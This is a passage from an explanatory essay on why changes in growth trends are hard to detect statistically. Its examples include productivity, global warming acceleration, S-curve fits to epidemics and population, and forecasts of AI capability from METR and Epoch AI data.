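new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The rule is a Kalman filter, which adjusts the estimate of growth after each new figure according to how much of the forecast error is likely to last. After a permanent change in growth, the estimate moves less than halfway to the new rate in five years. Applied to the latest figure alone, the filter would have raised the estimate in January 2000 from 1.4 to about 1.6 per cent. Applied to all the data then available, it gave 1.9 per cent, so about two thirds of the increase from 1.4 per cent came from revisions to earlier years.

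The slowdown of the 1970s took just as long to recognize. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 per cent in 1970, 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979.

Formal tests were also slow to settle the matter. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used productivity in durable-goods manufacturing to illustrate tests for breaks of unknown date. His 650 monthly growth figures ran from 1947 to April 2001, about six years after the speed-up began. Edge and colleagues, with yearly data up to 2003, tested for a single break in the postwar period. The p-value, the probability of so strong a result if growth never changed, was about 10 per cent for businesses outside farming and about 1 per cent with farming included. The test may have performed poorly because it allows only one break, while growth first slowed and then recovered.

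### The dispute over faster global warming

Temperature has risen in nearly a straight line since the 1970s, not exponentially. Testing whether that line has become steeper is the same problem as testing for a bend on a logarithmic chart, except that the slope is measured in degrees per year instead of doublings per year.

Beaulieu and colleagues analysed four global temperature records up to 2023. When they fitted straight lines that had to join at each break, every record showed a break around 1970 and none afterwards. In the HadCRUT data since 1970, the most likely date for a further break was 2012. The warming rate rose by 53 per cent at that point, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year, but the change was 1.53 standard errors from zero. The cutoff for significance was 2.01 for a date fixed beforehand and 3.11 for a date found by searching the data, so the change would not have been significant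 even if 2012 had been chosen in advance. To reach the higher cutoff, the later rate would have had to be 0.039°C a year, about double the earlier one.

Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledge that a result like this cannot show that warming has stayed at the same rate. The year 2023 was also hotter than 99 per cent of the outcomes their fitted trend predicted, but one very hot year is weak evidence about a slope.

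Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), repeated the test with 2024 included and also fell short of 95 per cent confidence. They then removed the estimated temperature effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. In all five of their adjusted records, the same method found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99 per cent confidence.

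The findings "not detectable" and "significant" can both be correct because the two teams tested different series, as Foster told Carbon Brief in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*. The adjusted HadCRUT data warm by 0.034°C a year after the break, about 0.015°C a year faster than before. With Beaulieu and colleagues' standard error of 0.0065°C, that increase would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero, below the 3.11 needed for significance. The standard error would have to fall by about a quarter for the increase to be significant. El Niño alone shifts global temperature up or down for a year or more, so removing its effect can plausibly reduce the standard error by that much.

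Whether to believe the acceleration therefore depends mostly on the adjustment. In its favour, Foster and Rahmstorf adapted a method they had published in 2011 rather than inventing one to produce this result. But the adjustment is an estimate, and Lenssen objects in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026) that the tests treat it as exact. If some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 remains in the data, it can distort the result most because those years are at the end of the series. Foster and Rahmstorf list this among their limitations. Without those two years, the result still reached 95 per cent confidence in two of the five records.

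*Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach* (2026) points out that some seasonality remains in monthly temperatures because different months warm at different rates. This could affect the adjustment, which uses monthly data, but it matters less for the search for a break, which used yearly averages.

Other climate scientists disagree about how much the new result proves. Claudie Beaulieu told Paddison (2026), in *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery*, that the agreement of all five records was a good sign, but she questioned how completely the adjustment had removed the natural effects. The five records describe the same weather, so they are not five independent confirmations. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw no evidence of acceleration, but *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) supports Foster and Rahmstorf's main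 conclusion with a different statistical method.

Even if warming has accelerated, the test doesn't show what form the change took. Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a smooth curve whose slope rises steadily, and it too fit better than a constant rate, with over 98 per cent confidence. They note that the curve and the model with a break cannot both be right. The curve puts current warming at 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, depending on the record, while the model with a break gives 0.34 to 0.42°C.

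Other measurements may show an acceleration sooner than the global average does. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) cut the record off at successively earlier dates and found that acceleration became detectable earlier in some regions, especially at high latitudes, than in the global average. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre in 2024, one expert pointed out that satellites and ocean instruments already showed the Earth taking up heat at an increasing rate, with less year-to-year fluctuation than surface temperatures.

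## Why the turning point of an S-curve is hard to place before it has passed

As a quantity grows towards a ceiling, its growth rate falls a little with every increase, so there is no single date on which one growth rate gave way to another. Tests for a break are designed to find such a date. For most of the rise the slowdown is too small to see, so a forecaster has to predict the turning point with little evidence of it in the data.

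### How far a logistic curve falls below an exponential

The formula for the logistic curve is

y(t) = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and k sets the early growth rate. Long before t₀ the curve is almost the same as the exponential

E(t) = L·exp(k(t − t₀))

which is the path the series would follow if it had no ceiling. Dividing one by the other gives

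y/E = 1/(1 + exp(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

The curve's percentage shortfall from its matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1 per cent below the exponential at 1 per cent of the ceiling, 10 per cent below at 10 per cent, and half as high as the exponential at the inflection point. The growth rate drops by the same fraction, since y′/y = k(1 − y/L), where y is the curve's height, L is the ceiling and k is the exponential's growth rate.

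For a series that starts out doubling every six months, the slowdown looks like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Time from the inflection point | Shortfall in doublings | Growth rate in doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 months before | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 19 months before | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 10 months before | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 10 months after | 2 | 0.5 |
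| 90% | 19 months after | 3.3 | 0.2 |

With noise of 0.5 doublings, as in the earlier examples, the shortfall is smaller than a typical error until the series reaches 29 per cent of its ceiling. By then, a series that began at a thousandth of the ceiling has completed eight of its ten doublings.

An analyst doesn't know in advance which exponential matches the early growth, and has to estimate it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The line tilts to follow part of the bend, which makes the bend harder to detect. In five years of noise-free quarterly data that end exactly at the inflection point, the last value lies 0.44 doublings below the best straight line, and no other value is more than 0.25 doublings away from it. If each point also has noise of 0.5 doublings, an analyst who knew the exact shape of the bend and tested for it would get a significant result only about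 31 per cent of the time.

### Many ceilings, one set of early data

Suppose the unlimited series stands at 16 today and still doubles every six months. The table compares it with three logistic curves that had the same start.

| Ceiling | Value today | Inflection point | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.4 | in 8 months | 35 | 40 |
| 160 | 14.5 | in 20 months | 98 | 154 |
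| 1,600 | 15.8 | in 40 months | 221 | 1,151 |
| None | 16 | never | 256 | 4,096 |

Today's values in the last three rows differ by at most 0.14 doublings, about a quarter of a typical error. Even with the lowest ceiling, today's value is only one typical error below the exponential. Four years later, though, the highest value is a hundred times the lowest.

Rearranging the growth-rate formula shows why the ceiling is so hard to estimate. It gives L = y/(1 − r/k), where r is the present growth rate on the same scale as k. Suppose the series is at a tenth of its ceiling, so that growth has slowed from 2 doublings a year to 1.8. A growth rate estimated from eight quarters of data with the usual noise has a standard error of about 0.31 doublings a year. An estimate of 1.49, one standard error too low, would put the ceiling at about four times the present value instead of ten, and an estimate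 of 2.11, one standard error too high, would imply no ceiling.

All of this takes the logistic shape for granted. Another common S-curve, which Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human mortality, is

y(t) = L·exp(−exp(−b(t − t₀)))

The inflection point of a Gompertz curve comes at about 37 per cent of its ceiling, compared with 50 per cent for a logistic curve. A series with its inflection point at 16 would therefore level off at about 43 if it followed a Gompertz curve, but at 32 if it followed a logistic one.

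An early slowdown implies different amounts of remaining growth on a Gompertz curve and a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, the relative growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of L/y, where y is the current level and L is the ceiling, so it halves as y rises from 1 to 10 per cent of L. On a logistic curve, it drops by only about a tenth over that stretch. An analyst who sees that the growth rate has fallen to half its early value could therefore conclude that the series can still grow tenfold if the curve is Gompertz, but only double if it is logistic.

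In *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, Molina-Cuevas (2020) fitted several S-curves to confirmed cases up to 28 April 2020. For the United States, a Gompertz curve had an adjusted R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.9998, and a logistic curve had 0.9977. Both fitted the data closely, but the Gompertz curve levelled off at 1.35 million cases and the logistic curve at 1.04 million. For the European Union, the predicted length of the outbreak was 265 days with one curve and 177 days with the other.

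The curves agreed on the inflection point to within three days in the European Union and one day in the United States, but by then it had already passed in both places. A stricter comparison, which penalises extra parameters, also rejected the logistic curve by odds of more than 10³¹ to 1. Those odds are too large because the calculation wrongly treats each day's cumulative total as an independent measurement, but the preference for the other shapes is probably right. Even so, the better-fitting curve did not forecast the pandemic, as later waves took the American total far past both ceilings.

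### Why fitted S-curves look more certain than they are

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give a general account of these failures ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). They write any such curve as

y′ = k·H(y)·y

The damping factor H starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling, L. For the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L. The growth rate k can be estimated well from early data, because growth is then almost undamped. But the ceiling and the inflection point depend on H at values of y that the series has not yet reached.

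Some forms of damping don't show up in early data. Suppose H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. The series grows exactly exponentially until the halfway mark, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before then could not reveal the ceiling. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, call this a lack of structural identifiability. When a model lacks only practical identifiability, the answer is in the data but hidden by noise, so more or cleaner data can help. Fixing a structural problem usually requires a different model.

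The logistic formula has only three parameters, so three noise-free values are enough to determine all of them. A computer can then calculate a ceiling and an error interval, but the interval is correct only if the damping really is a straight line. This is an assumption about the unseen part of the curve, and it adds information that is not in the data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

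Sandberg and colleagues give an example from marketing. Textbooks divide the buyers of a new product into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The inflection point comes as sales pass from the early to the late majority, but the first years of data come only from innovators and early adopters. If these groups behave differently from the rest, their purchases can't be used to predict when the majority will lose interest. They also simulated two epidemics, each in a population with two groups that differed in immunity and incubation period. Case numbers in the two epidemics matched for 18 days and then diverged widely.

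Fits to early data tend to err in one direction, usually placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current value. In one simulated outbreak, the estimated inflection date kept moving later along with the forecast date until the actual inflection, around day 20.

The shortfall formula explains part of this. Fitting can reveal a ceiling only once the bend is visible, which with noise of 0.5 doublings means that the curve is already at about 30 per cent of its ceiling or more. The fitted inflection point can then be at most 1.3 doublings ahead. If chance has pushed the last few points down, the fitted curve will have a nearby ceiling that does not exist. When the points are too high instead, the best logistic curve is indistinguishable from an exponential, and few people would publish it as an S-curve.

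Forecasters repeated the mistake with peak oil for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts put the peak soon after they were published. Output kept rising, so the forecasts failed even though oil is finite and its production records are long. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 put the coronavirus pandemic's peak in October of that year and its final total at 14.12 million infections. A little over a year later, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

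Outside knowledge, such as the early growth rate, helps in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the rising part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the early growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These results probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers assumed beforehand that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the middle of that range is the right answer. When no outside knowledge is available, they suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early. Modis, the physicist who objected to Kurzweil's knee, recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

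### The epidemic in Spain

Epidemics should be a favourable case, because the mechanism is well understood and new figures arrive daily. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested whether this is enough to place the turning point, which they defined as the peak in the number of people currently infected. That peak usually comes somewhat after the inflection point in cumulative cases.

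They used a standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or removed (recovered or dead), and added a group in confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infected people infect others at a rate β and leave the infected group at a rate ρ. While only a small part of the population has been infected, the number of infected people grows at the rate

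β × (share of the population outside confinement) − ρ

The share outside starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). If it falls below ρ/β, the epidemic peaks and declines. Otherwise growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. On a logarithmic chart the line bends downward in both cases, so the bend doesn't show that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities had closed. They used a Bayesian method, which yields a range of parameter values compatible with the data. The epidemic peaked in 26 per cent of the compatible outcomes, while in the other 74 per cent confinement only slowed the spread. Although the model fitted the past well, its 95 per cent interval ranged from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially.

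In their typical fit, β is 0.425 a day and ρ is 0.021, so the epidemic peaks only if less than 4.9 per cent of people remain outside confinement. With q at 0.062 and p, the fraction of confined people who go out again each day, at 0.007, the share outside settles at 10 per cent and cases end up doubling every 31 days. If p were 0.003, the share would settle at 4.6 per cent and the epidemic would eventually decline. But on day 18 the share outside is 36 per cent in the first case and 34 per cent in the second, and the difference in p has hardly begun to affect the case numbers.

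Spain reached its peak around 18 April. This doesn't prove the 26 per cent figure wrong, because on 30 March, the day after the data ended, the government also closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Another limit on such forecasts is that people change their behaviour during an epidemic, sometimes in response to the forecasts themselves, and a curve fitted to earlier behaviour can't account for the change.

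Castro and colleagues showed that poor data were not the main obstacle by fitting their model to the growth phase of noise-free data generated from its own equations. They used parameters under which the epidemic is never brought under control. The paths compatible with the data still varied widely, and 3 per cent of them had a peak. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Fits made after the real peak looked precise, but their predictions went wrong about two weeks ahead, and the forecast date for cases to fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

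Chance adds to the difficulty in small outbreaks. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, a theoretical study, finds that even if a forecaster knows every rate exactly, the standard deviation of an outbreak's final size is larger than the average final size unless control measures are extremely effective.

Turning points become much easier to place once they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applies a more flexible S-curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had three turning points. The method could detect them 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. With data up to 25 May, the estimated final total for the phase containing the last turning point was 223 cases, with an interval from 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first interval. *Simple framework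 for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports the same pattern for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the final size converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

Some papers claim to have predicted a turning point in advance. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 correctly placed the turning point on 13 April. Three days' notice is useful to a hospital, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because so many people were fitting curves to the same pandemic that some would probably have been right by chance.

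### A sigmoid fitted to METR's chart

Early in 2026, three researchers at the Wharton business school claimed that AI had already passed its inflection point. In *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. METR had also tried S-curves and had found inflection points far in the future. One would expect fits of the same family of curves to the same chart to disagree like this if the data don't determine the ceiling.

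The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani themselves warn that this comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes and scored both curves that way, but METR had fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Their models also have more parameters, and they tested both curves on the data used for fitting, where extra parameters help.

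Fitting in minutes also gives more weight to models with longer horizons. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 138 minutes on METR's old suite. A 10 per cent error is therefore 0.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 13.8 for GPT-5, and squaring these errors makes GPT-5's count about 1,200 times as much. On a logarithmic scale the two count equally. A fit in minutes therefore follows the last few models closely and gives almost no weight to the early years of the trend, although a long record of steady growth is the best evidence for an exponential. The advantage gained by fitting in minutes is also small compared with the measurement error. METR's change of suite moved its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 76 minutes, about four times the exponential's typical error.

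The fit's ceiling is twice its value on 6 June 2025, and METR's own measurements give a good idea of that value. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and a curve that misses by about 5 minutes has to pass between them in early June. The result depends on the suite:

| | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
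| Approximate value on 6 June 2025 | 115 | 163 |
| Implied ceiling | 230 | 325 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | not measured | about 720 |

On the old suite, Opus 4.5 was a quarter above the implied ceiling. On the new one, it had nearly reached the ceiling less than six months after the supposed midpoint, and Opus 4.6 then measured more than twice the ceiling. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to 318 minutes, so that measurement alone can't quite exclude a ceiling of 325 minutes, but later measurements make that ceiling very hard to defend. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's plot, which ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, as still showing an exponential increase, and press reports of the November update suggest a horizon of about 40 hours. By April, Epoch AI had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability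 measures it examined.

The same researchers also proposed a more elaborate model, which these figures do not refute as directly. It multiplies two S-curves. The first represents the abilities of the base model and has its inflection point on 21 November 2024. The second represents reasoning, the step-by-step working that newer models learn in later training, and has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. As the first curve levels off, growth in the second can keep the product rising quickly for a time.

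Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove that their model leads to an inflection point in the near future, but this follows from its assumptions. They acknowledge that the model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, that breakthroughs cannot be predicted from the data, and that multiplying the components is an assumption that needs testing. Until about 3 July 2026, the model's projections were similar to METR's exponential, so earlier measurements could hardly have distinguished between them. Growth since then is evidence against a plateau, though METR's new tasks make the comparison imprecise.

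The paper's stated aim was more modest than its title: to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, without claiming to offer a rigorous forecast of its own. That argument is reasonable, because a curve with a very different future also fit the existing data. But it applies equally to the paper's own inflection date, which later models overtook within months.

### Every exponential ends, but on what date?

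Exponential growth in any quantity that depends on finite resources eventually becomes an S-curve, so the trend cannot be extended indefinitely. People who doubt steep forecasts often make this point, but it does not help with a forecast for the next two years, because it applies equally to a series at a thousandth of its ceiling and a series at a third of it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, describes three cases in which forecasters expected growth or decline to level off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and official forecasters repeatedly assumed that each year's large additions of solar power would not grow much further. The third example, which the post ranks first, is the Wharton sigmoid. Three examples chosen because they failed can't show how often such forecasts are wrong,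 but their errors match the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in their simulations.

For anyone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has run for A years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is then

x/(A + x)

The post dates AI's present trend from 2019, so A is seven years and the chance of an end within two years is 22 per cent. But by the post's rule, A should be counted from the last change in the trend, and several of the measures described above sped up around 2024. Counting from then makes A two years and the chance 50 per cent. Lindy's law is a reasonable guard against assuming that the turn must be now, but it is too sensitive to the starting date to give a date for the turn.

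Independent knowledge of the ceiling does much better. Well before the inflection point, the time left until it arrives is approximately

log₂(L/y) × the early doubling time

Doubling the estimate of the ceiling, L, delays the estimated inflection point by only one doubling time. If the series doubles every six months, a forecaster who is wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten misses the date by about 20 months. An engineer with a rough estimate of how many chips the factories could make, or how much electricity the grid could supply, may be able to date a slowdown to within a year or two while the growth curve still looks straight on a logarithmic chart. Nobody has a comparable limit for METR's time horizon, because it isn't clear what would stop the length of tasks from growing, or at what length.

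## Comparing steady and accelerating curves by how well they predict

A steady line with unlucky noise, a line with a break and a smoothly accelerating curve can all closely fit the same past data. An analyst can choose between them by checking how well each would have predicted the figures that came next. Without that check, the analyst can place far too much confidence in a close fit to the past.

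### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

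(dN/dt)/N = N/K

The solution is the hyperbola N = K/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀. Each doubling takes half the time that remains until then. For the fit, von Foerster and his students also allowed an exponent:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Least squares gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 (13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. The fitted curve typically differed from the estimates by 7 per cent.

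The next table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions, and with an exponential that grows by 2 per cent a year, about the rate in the 1960s.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

When the date came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The assumption of ever-faster growth therefore failed within a few years of publication, and the rate has since fallen below 1 per cent a year.

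The population forecasts held up much longer. They were closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and the population fell behind the formula only around 1993. Umpleby's publication list includes two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The formula's growth rate was only 1.6 per cent in the mid-1960s, so the real population pulled ahead, and the formula took decades to catch up. A curve can still closely predict the level of a series long after its growth rate has become wrong.

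The date was also less certain than the 5.5-year error suggests. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the formula by hand, notes that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with k = 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

### Why a more flexible curve fits the past at least as well

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a quantity. Steady exponential growth is then a straight line, y = a + bt, and a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², allows the growth rate to change. The line is the quadratic with c = 0, so the best least-squares quadratic never fits the data worse than the best line. With noisy data it almost always fits a little better, even if the underlying growth is steady. The BIC corrects for this by penalizing the extra parameter, while testing on later data directly measures how much the added flexibility worsens predictions.

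Suppose a quantity really does double every six months, and noise shifts each half-yearly reading. In doublings since the start, the true values are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, and the readings are

0.3, 0.9, 1.7, 3.1, 4.4, 4.8, 6.1, 6.9

An analyst who has only the first five readings sees what looks like acceleration. The best straight line typically misses those readings by 0.25 doublings, and the best quadratic by only 0.07. But the quadratic predicts 6.2 for the sixth reading, which turns out to be 4.8. The prediction is 1.4 doublings too high, an overestimate by a factor of 2.6.

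### Scoring forecasts with an expanding window

Expanding-window validation repeats this test at every date the data allow:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to a cutoff date.
2. Use the fitted curves to predict the later points, and record the misses.
3. Move the cutoff forward by one observation and do the same again.
4. For each curve, square the misses, average them and take the square root.

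Starting with the first four readings and predicting only the next one each time gives these forecasts:

| Readings used | Next reading | Line's forecast | Quadratic's forecast | Line's miss | Quadratic's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The line scores better, with an error of 0.37 doublings against 0.75 for the quadratic, although the quadratic came closer in two of the four forecasts. The quadratic is behind because of one bad forecast. Without that forecast, it would score better than the line, at 0.29 against 0.36. A ranking based on so few forecasts could easily change, and the four are not independent because they share most of their data.

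The comparison also depends on how far ahead the curves predict. In the earlier example of superexponential growth, the rate climbs from two doublings a year to three over the first year. After t years, this series is t²/2 doublings above one that stays at two a year. The gap is an eighth of a doubling after six months and half a doubling after twelve, so short forecasts barely separate the two curves. Longer forecasts separate the curves better, but fewer of them can be checked against a short record.

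### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this method to four measures of AI capability. Two were the ECI, extended back to March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For the third, Epoch AI combined several mathematics benchmarks into an index, and for the fourth it built a similar index from WeirdML V2, a coding test. The mathematics index uses a standard model from educational testing:

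probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's paper on that index cautions that methods for joining different benchmarks remain largely untested, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability.

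The study fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | steady |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a jump, a change of slope or both |
| Piecewise line | one line or two, as the BIC decides | steady, or one break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | slope rises, but ever more slowly |
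| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | slope rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | slope rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(ct) | slope rises by a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at the date t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so the single line represents exponential growth in hours, and all the accelerating curves represent superexponential growth.

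Epoch AI prepared each series in the four ways described earlier, two based on individual releases and two on daily values. The first fits used at least four or five points. Epoch AI scored forecasts of the next point and of all points within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month forecasts in advance as the main test.

Epoch AI then tested how fragile each ranking was by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time in the daily series. It counted a curve as one of the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal significance test.

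Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single line from 2023 onward. Across these three, splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others, so the series had both a level jump and a break.

On WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best. The test gives a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The first WeirdML forecasts used data up to January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models came out, so none of them covered the transition. The ECI forecasts did cover it, because they began in June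 2024, before those models came out.

The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

Several accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Their forecasts differ widely, because the reasoning split continues in a straight line while the hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date. The hyperbola must fail before then, as von Foerster's did, even if it predicts the next six months well.

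Two features of the design further limit the conclusion. Expanding-window validation fits each curve only to earlier data, but the people who choose the curves can know the later data. By April 2026 everyone in the field knew that reasoning models had succeeded, while a forecaster in June 2024 was unlikely to propose a separate line for them. The list of curves also includes no S-curve, such as the sigmoid that the Wharton researchers fitted to METR's data. The study is good evidence that progress was faster after 2024 than before, but it did not test whether progress was about to level off.

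### Two dates for one acceleration

In a simpler analysis of the ECI published earlier, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 record-setting models among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 possible dates for the break, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

The evidence for a break was moderate. The difference in BIC implies odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break, which would raise an initial 10 per cent probability to 39 per cent. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines had a better BIC than the single line about 80 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent intervals are March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, though the April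 study later did. In its newsletter, Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

A later analysis places the change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models.

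September 2024 is just outside the interval for the first date, but the two analyses needn't conflict. The later one lets the lines start at different heights. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the other one, and the gap grows by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines would meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. If there really was a jump in September, an analysis that forces the lines to meet has to put the break some months too early, and April 2024 is about the date one would expect from it.

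Both announcements came long after the event. The first analysis includes a model released on 17 December 2025, and Aigazine had reported the result by 25 December, about 20 months after the April break. The reasoning split appeared in the study of 16 April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models, and the update with separate yearly rates used data from almost two years after those models. These delays are close to the two years needed to confirm a break in the earlier worked example. Statistical noise wasn't the only cause, because Epoch AI didn't publish its paper on the index until December 2025. The April date is also only a rough turning point, since the best estimate was never precise to within a year.

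### How METR's doubling time depends on the starting year

The same question arises with METR's doubling times. In January 2026, METR published three, which differ only in the start date of the fitted line. The last column projects growth at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Line fitted to | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
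| Full series, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 9 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 11 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours |

If growth was slower before 2024, a line fitted to the full series averages the slow years with the fast ones. Starting the fit later removes the slow years but leaves fewer models and a shorter period. By the earlier formula for a line fitted on its own, a slope from two years of evenly spaced data has about six and a half times the standard error of a slope from seven. The three doubling times also aren't independent evidence, because all three include the models since 2024.

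According to Globaia, which charts METR's data, the leading horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, which favours the fastest rate. But METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, and the slowest forecast is only one doubling too low. A single measurement at that length could be off by about as much. METR's March correction would also lower all three forecasts a little. With the newer data, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, almost the same as in January.

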